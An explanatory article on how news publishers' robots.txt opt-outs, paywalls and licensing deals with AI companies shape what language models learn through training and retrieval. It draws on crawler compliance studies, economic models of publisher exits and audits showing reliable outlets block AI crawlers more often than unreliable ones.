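# How publisher opt-outs and licensing deals change what AI models know and get wrong

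## How news reaches a language model and how publishers refuse or sell access

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. News makes up a sizeable part of that text. Washington Post journalists and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI analysed C4, a Google dataset that developers have used to train several models, and found that "News and Media" accounted for 13% of its tokens (the word fragments that models process), according to a 2024 factsheet from Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. The category was loose and included Wikipedia.

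Since 2023, many news publishers have issued opt-outs, which are instructions telling AI companies not to collect or use their pages. Some have also signed licensing deals, which are contracts that let a chosen AI company use their content. People disagree about whether this leaves models less informed about the world, and they often treat three separate events as one: text leaving the accessible web, a model becoming less informed, and a model giving a false answer. Text can leave the accessible web without making a model less informed, because other sites may carry the same facts. A model that lacks a fact can also respond "I don't know" instead of giving a false answer.

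### Two routes into an answer

If a regional newspaper reports that the town council has voted to close the swimming pool, the story can get into an AI assistant's answer in two ways.

One route is through training. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, copies the article. It may belong to an AI company or to Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2008. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), Common Crawl deliberately does not clean up its collection, so developers strip out page code, delete duplicates, cut back some languages and discard pages they judge undesirable. C4, RefineWeb and FineWeb are all filtered versions of Common Crawl, and FineWeb-Edu keeps only the English text in FineWeb that scores high for educational quality. Datasets of this kind supplied over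 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama. Those models are old, and developers now publish little about what goes into new ones.

If the pool story passes the filters, it becomes a few hundred words among trillions. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. The model may retain some of the story's facts. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from training alone, without search. The model may retain nothing usable from a story that appeared only once, on one small site.

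The other route is retrieval, which the industry also calls grounding. When a resident asks an assistant whether the pool is still open, the assistant searches, fetches a few pages and writes its answer from them. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining grounding* that a grounded answer comes with a record of the passages behind it and the queries that found them, which knowledge stored in the model's parameters lacks. Retrieval can pick up the story soon after publication, and the newspaper may get a link, but the model's parameters don't change. If the assistant cannot reach the newspaper's page, it has to use another page or rely on what it learned in training.

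The two routes can overlap. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a company may train on its users' conversations. An article that an assistant fetched for a user could then enter the training data in a chat log, even though the publisher had refused the company's training crawler.

### Refusing in robots.txt

The usual means of refusal is robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a website. In it, the site's owner names crawlers and lists the pages that each may or may not fetch. The convention dates from the 1990s, and obeying it is voluntary. A newspaper that wanted to appear in ChatGPT's search results, but did not want to supply training text, could publish this:

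```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. The names need more explanation, because they do not all denote the same sort of thing.

GPTBot is OpenAI's training crawler, and OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search features. A site can allow one and refuse the other, according to OpenAI's documentation. A site that refuses OAI-SearchBot won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though it can still appear as a navigational link. If a site allows both, OpenAI may crawl it only once and use the copy for both purposes. A third agent, ChatGPT-User, visits pages in response to users' questions. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to these visits because a Person starts the request. PPC Land reported in *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler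 documentation with significant policy changes* that OpenAI removed its commitment to follow robots.txt for ChatGPT-User in December 2025.

CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler. A single line refusing it affects every developer who builds on Common Crawl's archive, which can include companies whose own crawlers the publisher has never heard of.

Google-Extended is a robots.txt entry, not a crawler, and it only controls what Google may do with pages that its ordinary crawlers fetch anyway, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Bot (Token) Does Not Affect Google Search* (2024) explained. It covers both training future Gemini models and grounding answers in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers (PPC Land, *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*). A publisher therefore cannot use it to refuse training while staying in Gemini's answers.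 It does not affect Google Search, including the AI Overviews that Google shows with search results. Google began testing a separate switch for AI Overviews in June 2026, after the UK's competition authority required it to offer one. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* found that this switch does not affect training.

Most website owners don't distinguish between crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gathered robots.txt files from the million most visited sites and found that 64.1% contained only rules that applied to all crawlers. News publishers are more selective. The consultancy FT Strategies studied 70 publishers for *Robots.txt as strategic intent* and found that 39 fully blocked GPTBot, while only 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot.

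All of these rules apply only to the publisher's own site. If an aggregator or a rival paper carries the pool story, that site's robots.txt governs the copy.

### Terms of service, paywalls and network blocks

A workshop report on AI controls, which the RFC Editor issued in April 2026, distinguishes between declaring a preference and enforcing one. Robots.txt and terms of service both declare preferences. A publisher can use its terms of service to forbid training, retrieval or both. These terms do not block a crawler, but the publisher may be able to cite them in a later dispute.

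Paywalls and network blocks stop some crawlers. A paywall that withholds the article until the reader logs in closes both routes to the text behind it, though the headline and opening lines often remain public. With a network block, the publisher's server refuses requests that come from certain internet addresses or carry certain crawler names. Many sites hire a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai to run these blocks. OpenAI publishes the addresses its crawlers use, including those of ChatGPT-User, so a publisher can block user-requested visits even where robots.txt may not stop them. Google is harder to block because Google-Extended sends no requests of its own, and a site that blocked Google's ordinary crawlers would risk its place in Google Search.

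| Means of refusal | Training route | Retrieval route |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot in robots.txt | Closed to OpenAI's future training crawls | Open |
| CCBot in robots.txt | Closed to future Common Crawl copies, whoever trains on them | Open |
| OAI-SearchBot in robots.txt | Open | Closed in ChatGPT search, apart from navigational links |
| ChatGPT-User in robots.txt | Open | Possibly still open, since OpenAI may not apply the rule |
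| Google-Extended in robots.txt | Closed for future Gemini models | Closed in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, open in Google Search |
| Terms of service | Depends on the wording; no technical barrier | Depends on the wording; no technical barrier |
| Paywall | Closed for the text behind it | Closed for the text behind it |
| Network block | Closed to crawlers that the site can recognise | Closed to crawlers that the site can recognise |

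The industry advises publishers to combine these methods. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* refers to thirteen techniques, including firewall blocking, that the news industry standards body recommended in March 2026.

### An opt-out does not reach back in time

A crawler checks robots.txt when it fetches a page, so a refusal prevents only new copies. If CCBot copied the swimming-pool story in 2019 and the newspaper refused CCBot in 2023, the 2019 copy stays in Common Crawl's archive, and in any dataset developers have filtered from it, unless someone removes it. Most AI-specific refusals could not have come much earlier than 2023, because OpenAI told publishers how to block its crawlers on 7 August that year, and Google followed on 28 September.

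Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured how much of the older text in the FineWeb-Edu dataset comes from pages that sites now bar crawlers from collecting. The dataset records the address and collection date of every snippet, so they drew 25,000 addresses from each release since 2015 and compared them with the robots.txt rules in force in August 2025. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that now bar CCBot from those pages. The share for news could well differ, since the sample is educational text.

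A developer who wanted to respect publishers' current wishes could run the same comparison and delete any text that failed it. A developer who skips this step trains on the old copies, which is one reason to expect opt-outs to limit what models know about recent events more than about older ones. Deleting text from a dataset also doesn't change a model already trained on it. Opt-outs take effect much faster in retrieval. OpenAI says its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust to a changed robots.txt file.

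### Whether crawlers obey

Opting out through robots.txt works only if crawlers obey the file. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu and colleagues (2024) set up websites and monitored which crawlers visited. Over six months, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven respected robots.txt: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot, Applebot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching it.

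Liu and colleagues also prompted assistants to visit pages. The crawlers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant requested robots.txt first and stopped if it barred them. Of the 23 third-party crawlers they tested, 20 never requested the file, one usually did not, one failed to comply because of a bug, and one complied.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how bots responded to robots.txt rules of varying strictness. Under a total ban, a compliant bot should request only robots.txt, so they measured compliance as the share of a bot's requests that went to that file, with 1 meaning full compliance. Bots complied less as the rules tightened from a request to crawl slowly to a total ban, which is the rule publishers normally use to opt out. Crawlers for search-engine marketing complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search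 crawlers. This surprised Kim and colleagues, given press reports of AI bots ignoring the rules. Companies' public statements did not reliably predict what their bots did. PerplexityBot complied fairly often although its operator had said it would not, and BrightEdge's bot complied poorly despite the company's promise to respect the file.

Together, the two studies make it likely that GPTBot and CCBot stay away from sites that refuse them. They provide much less evidence about other crawlers. Server logs don't reveal an AI crawler that passes itself off as an ordinary browser, and an AI company could still obtain an article from a third party that scraped it. The favorable results for ChatGPT's user-requested visits also predate OpenAI's change of policy in December 2025.

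### One instruction for several companies

Publishers have long complained about having to name every crawler separately. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to honour a single shared instruction against AI training. The proposal comes from an Anthropic employee, Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft submitted that day to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardised robots.txt. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

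```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a purpose where robots.txt would normally name a crawler. It does so because software such as Google's discards robots.txt lines it does not recognise but accepts a new name in the existing format. This example refuses training on the whole site except the press kit. A blanket rule for all crawlers does not count as a refusal under the scheme, so no robots.txt file already on the web expressed a preference under it when the draft appeared. If a site states no preference, training is permitted.

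The instruction covers less than some headlines implied. It applies to how companies use a page and does not stop crawlers from fetching it. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* stressed that it also does not affect text that companies have already collected. In early November, none of the four companies fully honoured the instruction. Anthropic said it had started to, OpenAI gave its timeline as "the coming months", Microsoft gave a date of 1 February 2027, and Google aimed for some time in 2027. Meta welcomed the idea but did not commit to it.

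The same three lines will also have different effects at different companies. Google plans to treat them as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site has set Google-Extended separately, so a newspaper that only meant to refuse training would also drop out of grounded answers in the Gemini apps. Microsoft applies them only to training and is adding a separate, page-by-page setting for grounding. One option in that setting lets Microsoft's own Copilot use a page but withholds it from the grounding service Microsoft sells to other businesses.

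In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) doubts that training was the most pressing issue to settle. The industry's attention has moved to how models use web pages when answering, and the IETF's working group is still arguing over how to define those uses. Kelley's draft has no official standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit a draft and over 1,000 arrive each year. Cooper still thinks it could become the standard in practice if the four largest search and AI providers adopt it. European policy may help, because most of the largest American and European model developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to follow machine-readable preferences.

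### What a licensing deal can grant

A licensing deal can reopen either route to one company while the publisher keeps it closed to others. Sometimes this is visible in robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some newspapers, including Le Monde and the Washington Post, allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked others. But the file cannot show what the company may do with the pages, and a contract can grant at least three rights, separately or together.

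A training right lets the developer use articles to adjust a model's parameters. The model keeps what it learns after the contract ends, unless the developer retrains or retires it, and readers who benefit may never see the newspaper's name. A display right lets the assistant summarise, quote or link to articles when it answers. Early deals already included display rights. The Reuters Institute cites the German publisher Axel Springer, which allowed OpenAI to answer users' questions with news from its sites. Display alone adds nothing to the knowledge stored in the model's parameters, and the right expires with the contract.

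Archive access determines which articles the company receives. A publisher can hand over decades of back issues, including stories that no crawler could have collected because they were behind a paywall or never appeared online. How the company may use them depends on the contract's other terms. If the contract allows only display, an assistant could cite a 1987 report on the opening of the swimming pool, but the underlying model would learn nothing from it. If training is also allowed, the model could learn what the report says and answer questions about it without searching.

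## Four views of what opt-outs and deals do to models' knowledge

Opt-outs and licensing deals change which pages an AI company may use. People who study the matter disagree about how this affects the models, and four views recur, two about opt-outs and two about deals. Some of these views are compatible. For example, someone could believe that opt-outs do little harm to models' knowledge and still object to the deals.

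### The best outlets leave first

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 websites for *Consent in Crisis* and found that restrictions on AI crawlers were rising. They described a rapid decline of the "AI data commons", the pool of web text open to anyone training a model. A smaller pool isn't necessarily worse, because if outlets left at random, the remaining text would be of roughly the same quality.

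More reliable news outlets seem more likely to opt out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets rated highly for factual reporting by Media Bias/Fact Check refuse GPTBot far more often than low-rated ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60% of reputable news sites fully barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites.

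The pessimistic argument is that these opt-outs make models less accurate. The big AI companies' crawlers mostly obey robots.txt, so new training text contains less from accurate outlets and proportionally more from inaccurate ones. A model learns to predict the text it is trained on, so it picks up more of the inaccurate sites' errors. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues add that the problem could compound: crawlers collect false stories from open sites, models repeat them, other sites publish the output, and the next crawl collects it again. Peukert (2025) argues more generally, in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, that opt-outs bias training data. A small number of rightsholders account for most opt-outs, so the works that disappear differ systematically from the works that stay.

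Nobody in this group has shown that skewed text leads to a worse model. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training dataset or test any model. Developers also filter what they collect, and may throw out much of the junk. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for a decline in the "educational quality" of FineWeb, as scored by a language model, and found a slight rise. That score does not measure factual accuracy, so the result doesn't refute the argument, but anyone who predicts a general decline in the quality of training text has to explain the rise.

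### Why good publishers might leave first

The audits record who has left. Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, tries to explain why good publishers would go before bad ones. In this model an AI search engine answers questions directly from publishers' pages, and each publisher decides whether to stay open to its crawler or close. Five quantities matter:

- θ (theta) is the publisher's quality, from 0 to 1.
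- e is the extraction rate, the share of a page's value that the engine keeps without sending a reader back. At e = 0 it behaves like a classic search engine. At e = 1 publishers get nothing.
- r is what search traffic would earn a publisher, per unit of quality, if the engine kept nothing.
- ω (omega) is what the alternatives earn per unit of quality: subscriptions, licences and readers who come directly.
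- κ (kappa) is the recurring cost of closing, which is the same for every publisher.

Peyronnet assumes that κ < ω < r. This means that full search traffic is worth more than the alternatives, but the alternatives are good enough that the best publisher would close if search traffic stopped.

An open publisher earns r(1 − e)θ. A closed one earns ωθ − κ. The publisher therefore stays open if

r(1 − e)θ ≥ ωθ − κ

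Collecting the θ terms gives θ[ω − r(1 − e)] ≤ κ. When the bracket is zero or negative, search still pays at least as well as the alternatives and everyone stays. When it is positive, dividing by it gives a ceiling on the quality of the publishers that stay:

θ ≤ κ / (ω − r(1 − e))

The ceiling matters only when e exceeds 1 − (ω − κ)/r, because the ceiling then falls below 1, the quality of the best publisher.

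With r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.1, and publishers' quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, departures begin at e = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the alternatives already pay more per unit of quality, but not enough to cover the cost of closing, so no publisher closes. At e = 0.7, the ceiling is 0.1 / (0.6 − 0.3), or one third. A publisher of quality 0.9 closes because it would earn 0.44 that way, compared with 0.27 if it stayed open. One of quality 0.2 stays open, since closing would cut its earnings from 0.06 to 0.02. Only the lowest-quality third of publishers remain open, and the average quality of open publishers falls from 0.50 to 0.17.

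Closing has the same fixed cost for every publisher, but the gain from closing grows with quality, so the best publishers are the first to find it worthwhile.

In the model, extraction also does damage in two other ways. Publishers that stay open earn less, so they produce less new material. They also shift from durable pages, which the engine exploits best, towards content such as live feeds that loses its value quickly. As e rises, the stock of open text therefore renews more slowly and goes stale faster. Up to a certain extraction rate, renewal can still outpace decay, and the stock settles at a smaller size. Above that rate, the stock shrinks towards nothing. In Peyronnet's own numerical example, where closing costs 0.3, publishers start to leave at e = 0.70 and collapse begins at about 0.74. With a closing cost of 0.1 and the example's other values, collapse begins at about 0.56, so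 the web at e = 0.7 in the calculation above would collapse rather than settle at a smaller size.

Peyronnet chose these numbers to make all three effects visible, not as estimates, and it isn't clear how large e is or how fast it is rising. Peyronnet cites a study in which Google's AI Overviews cut daily traffic to affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Peukert cites an early study in which traffic to American news outlets held steady after AI Overviews arrived, relative to traffic in the EU, where Google had not yet launched them.

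The cost of closing, κ, is a bigger problem. Adding a line to robots.txt costs almost nothing, and if κ is close to zero, the ceiling drops almost to zero as soon as the alternatives pay better than search. Bad publishers would then leave along with the good ones. If the cost instead grew in proportion to quality, all publishers would switch at the same time. Either way, publishers would no longer sort by quality, yet the audits find that unreliable sites stay open. Simpler explanations are that a site with no subscribers has no alternative income to protect, and that a propaganda publisher presumably wants AI models to absorb its text. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues suggest that operators of misinformation sites may lack the awareness, technical capacity or will to restrict crawlers.

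The model also limits publishers to a single choice between open and closed. In practice, many newspapers refuse GPTBot but stay in ChatGPT's search results. Refusing a training crawler doesn't reduce their search traffic, so the revenue comparison the model is based on applies much better to retrieval than to training.

Finally, θ has to stand for both earning power and reliability, but a gossip site with a huge audience would rank high on earning power and low on reliability. The model also represents only average quality, not individual facts. If a careful newspaper closes and a sloppy one prints the same council vote, average quality falls, but an AI can still learn about the vote.

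### Most facts survive in other copies

That possibility is the basis of the optimistic view of opt-outs. A model can learn that the council closed the swimming pool without seeing any particular article, because news outlets constantly repeat one another's facts. Agencies sell the same report to many papers, rivals follow up, and Wikipedia editors later summarise the coverage. One publisher's opt-out doesn't cover these other accounts.

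Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, provide the main evidence. They trained small models with and without opted-out text and found almost no difference in general knowledge, even when they also removed 1,158 news publishers from the data. They attribute this to republication and other sources of the same facts. They also searched their training data for long verbatim matches with New York Times articles. Filtering out the opted-out sites reduced the share of matching documents by only about a quarter, and many of the remaining matches were republished Times text.

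A calculation with invented numbers shows how powerful repetition could be. Suppose that 55% of outlets have closed, roughly the share of highly rated outlets that refuse GPTBot in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's audit, and that each outlet decides independently of the others. A fact stays accessible if at least one outlet that carries it is open. If k outlets carry it, the chance that all of them have closed is 0.55 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance that the fact stays accessible is

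1 − 0.55^k

The chance that at least one outlet carrying a fact remains available is 45% if only one outlet carried it, 83% if three did, and 99.7% if ten did. Losing more than half the outlets therefore has little effect on whether a national story remains available.

But outlets' decisions are linked, because editors react to the same events and newspapers with the same owner often share a policy. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 26 websites that switched from giving Perplexity's crawler partial access to blocking it completely in July 2024, a month after press reports that it was ignoring robots.txt. The three most restrictive sites in their sample belong to newspapers in Arkansas and Tennessee owned by WEHCO Media.

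The table compares independent decisions with two other invented cases. In one, a single owner decides for every outlet that carries the fact. In the other, outlets decide separately, but the fact belongs to a beat where 90% of outlets have closed. The overall rate can still be 55% if 20% have closed in an equally large group elsewhere.

| Outlets that carry the fact | Independent decisions, 55% closed | One owner decides for all, 55% chance of closing | Independent decisions, 90% closed on this beat |
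|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 3 | 83% | 45% | 27% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 45% | 65% |

When one owner controls every outlet that carries a fact, extra copies add no protection. On the heavily closed beat they help, but even with ten copies there is a one-in-three chance that the fact is gone. An overall closure rate is therefore a poor guide to which facts are at risk. That depends on which outlets carry a fact and whether those outlets tend to close together.

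A model may also fail to learn a fact that is still accessible. A crawler has to find an open copy, the developer's filters have to keep it, and the model has to retain the fact and produce it when someone asks. One copy among trillions of words may not be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs five open copies to learn a fact, and that ten outlets carry it, each with an independent 55% chance of closing to crawlers. The chance that at least one copy stays open is 99.7%, but the chance that at least five do, and the model learns the fact, is only about 50%.

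Fan and colleagues' own results point to this gap. Their models trained without opted-out text did slightly worse on questions about details from New York Times articles, even though republished Times text remained in the data. There is similar evidence for books, whose details seldom appear in many other places. Peukert cites work by Jia and Nagaraj in which language models gave systematically better answers about copyrighted books that were in their training data than about those that were not.

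Fan and colleagues used models with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and leave open whether their finding holds at larger scales. The effect of scale is hard to predict because a larger model might learn a fact from fewer copies, which would make the loss of duplicates less serious. But it might also learn more from articles that nobody repeats, and so lose more when those articles are removed.

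### Deals bring reporting back and pay for more of it

Licensing deals can restore models' access to reporting that publishers withhold by opting out. The deals often include paywalled articles, according to *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, a survey of the dispute by Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns for an open internet. Besides money, publishers may get attribution, better placement in answers, or technology for their own products.

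AI companies and publishers both defend these contracts. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company was "committed to supporting quality journalism" and was the only major AI company with partnerships with leading UK publishers. Owen Meredith, who runs the British publishers' body the News Media Association, argues that publishers need payment for the journalism that "enables AI to be accurate and up to date". At a US Senate hearing in 2024, one witness asked Congress to rule that AI companies need permission to use publishers' work. Once Congress did so, the witness said, "the free market will take care of the rest", as it had for music, film and sports rights.

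The economic case depends on Peukert's distinction between the stock of existing works and the flow of new ones. Paying for existing articles does not produce more of them, but it can change what publishers expect to earn from new ones. In Peukert's model, the value of an AI service depends partly on a maintenance ratio, which is the new work produced in a period divided by the existing work that goes out of date in that period, capped at 1. If a stock worth 1,000 articles loses a tenth of its value each year, maintaining it takes 100 new articles a year. If newsrooms that AI companies don't pay produce only 80, the ratio is 0.8 and the service gets worse, however much archive text it has. AI companies that want to answer questions about this year therefore have their own interest in keeping reporters employed.

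There is some evidence that creators respond this way, though not from newsrooms. Peukert reviews studies of stock-photo platforms in which contributions fell by about a fifth after a platform opened its images to AI training or let in AI-generated ones. None of the studies could show that lost income caused the drop. News output could plausibly fall too, but the size of the effect could be very different, because a newspaper has staff, subscribers and a print run and can't stop publishing as quickly as a photographer can stop uploading.

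Peukert is at best lukewarm about a free licensing market. In Peukert's model, such a market does better than letting AI companies use everything except what publishers have opted out, but no better, and in most scenarios worse, than a licence with a royalty set by a public authority. The market falls short because finding and bargaining with a vast number of rightsholders is costly. AI companies save effort by signing a few large ones and end up with patchy, unrepresentative text. In this view, deals bring back some good reporting but leave out most of the rest.

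Licence income creates another difficulty in Peyronnet's model because it is part of ω, the reward for closing. Raising ω from 0.6 to 0.7 in the worked case makes departures begin at e = 0.4 instead of 0.5. At e = 0.5, where nobody left before, the better half of publishers now close. A healthy market for licences would then move good reporting from the open web into private contracts, leaving less of it for everyone except the buyers. Peyronnet's proposed remedies avoid this by paying publishers to stay accessible, or by tying the fee to how much new work they produce.

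A deal also has to cover training if it is to add to a model's parametric knowledge. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, the Guardian's deal with OpenAI pays for short summaries and extracts in ChatGPT, which do not by themselves add to that knowledge. Deals also don't seem to protect publishers' traffic for long. *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, reports that publishers with deals at first got many more clicks from AI products than publishers without them, but that this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025. If so, publishers with deals have to rely on the fee, rather than extra clicks, to fund their reporting.

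### Deals let a few firms decide what is known

Critics of licensing can accept that deals improve answers and still object to AI companies choosing the sources. According to *AI's got news for you*, a report by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, 24% of people use AI to look for information every week. The companies behind these products make "invisible editorial choices" about which sources to use, and readers can't check them. Readers can see that a newsagent doesn't stock a certain paper, but they can't see what an AI answer leaves out.

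The companies then choose their partners for commercial reasons. Brookings divides the market into tiers. The top tier consists of confidential deals with publishers that have national or global brands and are the most likely to be able to sue. The bottom tier consists of local papers, regional broadcasters, indigenous media and publishers in languages other than English, which are almost entirely absent from the market. The town's only newspaper may be the sole source for the swimming-pool vote, but that doesn't make a deal with it commercially worthwhile for a large AI company.

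Licensing may also narrow the field of AI developers. Public Knowledge warns that if training text becomes expensive, only wealthy companies will be able to afford it, and they will probably choose the largest publishers with the richest archives. Universities, non-profit groups and open-source developers would be limited to whatever text remained open. A handful of companies and publishers would then hold a great deal of epistemic power, the ability to shape what other people believe or treat as known.

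IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) found that the BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet, did not appear among ChatGPT's sources in IPPR's tests, while the Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, came first. Tobitt reports that IPPR fears smaller and local outlets could be locked out if AI companies favour licensed titles.

The BBC is an awkward example, however, because it chose to block OpenAI's crawlers, and OpenAI says it respected that choice. Other assistants cited the BBC heavily. The Guardian's deal with OpenAI can't fully explain the newspaper's prominence, because it was also the leading source in Google's Gemini, and Google is not a party to that deal. For now, two assistants may give the same person quite different selections of sources, which would be surprising if a few contracts had settled what counts as known.

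In Peyronnet's model, more competition between AI companies makes the drain on publishers worse. An engine that extracts less bears the whole loss itself but shares the benefit with its rivals. In the numerical example, a single engine run for the long term sets an extraction rate of about 0.54, while five such engines end up at 0.69, close to the collapse point of 0.74. Readers would have more assistants to choose from, but those assistants would have less new reporting to draw on. This suggests that spreading control among more companies will not by itself pay for journalism, though the result depends on a simplified market in which the engines share queries equally.

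### The facts that would settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about values, especially who should control access to news, but evidence could resolve a good deal of it, starting with data on which outlets have opted out. Even a very high opt-out rate may do little harm if those outlets are scattered across regions and subjects, because models can learn the same facts from other outlets. That reasoning fails for a particular region or subject if the opt-outs cluster among the outlets that cover it.

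General knowledge tests are a poor way to find out whether opt-outs make models know less, because they mostly cover facts that appear on thousands of pages. A loss would show up first in questions about facts that only one or two outlets reported.

Deals can fill the gap only if they cover those same facts. Licensing the archive of a national paper whose scoops every rival also reports may add little that a model couldn't learn elsewhere. A deal with a small paper whose stories no one else reports could add more, but critics say AI companies rarely sign such deals.

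It is also unclear how often gaps become errors, since a model that never learned about the pool does not have to guess. Fan and colleagues found that their model trained without opted-out text was worse at rejecting false claims written to mislead it, which hints that missing text can cause errors as well as gaps. But the test did not involve missing local news, and how often a model guesses also depends on how its developer trained it to handle uncertainty.

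## Which outlets have closed to AI crawlers

Researchers can measure opt-outs from outside because robots.txt files are public and web archives keep old copies. Their audits consistently show that reliable news outlets refuse AI crawlers much more often than unreliable ones do. The percentages vary, mostly because researchers counted different things.

### The first year of refusals

The earliest large audit, by Longpre and colleagues, ends in April 2024 and is now out of date. They studied 14,000 websites whose text appears in three training datasets filtered from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). About 4,000 were the sites that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were chosen at random. They took monthly copies of each site's robots.txt from the Internet Archive. They counted a site's text as restricted if the file barred the whole site to at least one crawler run by any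 of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl.

Among the largest sites, the restricted share of news text rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year. Across all text in the three datasets, the restricted share rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%.

All of this text was still in the datasets. The 45% is the share of news text a developer would have lost by following every site's 2024 restrictions, including those aimed at other companies. Many sites had barred only OpenAI. Among C4's largest sites, those that barred OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the text, compared with 9.8% for those that barred Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for those that barred Meta's.

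### The gap between reliable and unreliable outlets

Later audits rated news sites for accuracy, which Longpre and colleagues had not done. The ratings usually came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation that assesses outlets by hand.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites for rules on 63 AI crawlers. As of May 2025, 60% of the reputable sites and 9% of the misinformation sites completely barred at least one of these crawlers. The reputable sites had high ratings for factual reporting and overall credibility, and at most a slight political lean. The misinformation sites had low ratings for both factual reporting and credibility, and a label such as "Questionable Source".

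Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the files of 3,668 rated outlets in September 2025 and looked only at GPTBot. They found that 55.4% of outlets with a high factual rating disallowed it, compared with 8.4% of those with a mixed rating and 3.7% of those with a low one. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) is the largest audit, covering 9,611 news and media publishers. It found that 47% of high-factual outlets restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of low-factual ones.

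| Audit | Date | What counts as refusing | More reliable outlets | Less reliable outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | Barring any of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | Barring GPTBot | 52.5% | 4.7% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Barring GPTBot | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| Zhu | Presented July 2026 | Restricting at least one AI crawler | 47% | 8% |

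An audit that checks for 63 crawlers will find more refusals than one that checks for only one, but the two 2025 audits report nearly the same figures for GPTBot alone. This is good evidence that the counts are right, but it doesn't confirm the outlet ratings, because both audits rely on Media Bias/Fact Check for those.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' main figures leave out sites with no robots.txt file, which were rare among reputable outlets but made up about a quarter of the misinformation sites. Counting every working site lowers the figures slightly, to 57.8% for reputable outlets and 6.7% for misinformation sites.

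Zhu's lower figure for reliable outlets may come from the larger sample, which probably includes more small publishers. Popular sites block AI crawlers more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites of all kinds barred GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the top million. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*, reports that BuzzStream, a digital PR company, checked almost 100 leading British and American news sites in January 2026 and found that 79% barred at least one training crawler. Exceptions included the Independent, Politico, Fox News and GB News, which allowed all 11 crawlers that BuzzStream checked.

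Reputable outlets tend to be more popular, which might explain part of the gap. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues looked at the misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most visited websites and could check 14 of them. Four barred at least one AI crawler, a higher rate than among misinformation sites in general but only about half the rate among reputable ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that popularity explains only part of the gap.

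### After 2024, longer lists

The gap opened fast. From Internet Archive copies, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable sites barring at least one AI crawler went from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, then crept up to nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites it went from 4.6% to 9.2%. Their figures for individual crawlers show what changed at the reputable sites:

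| Crawler barred | September 2023 | January 2024 | May 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 16% | 45% | 53% | 52% |
| CCBot | 5% | 33% | 41% | 48% |
| Google-Extended | Not yet launched | 31% | 39% | 44% |
| ChatGPT-User | Below 1% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| ClaudeBot | Below 1% | Below 2% | 7% | 42% |

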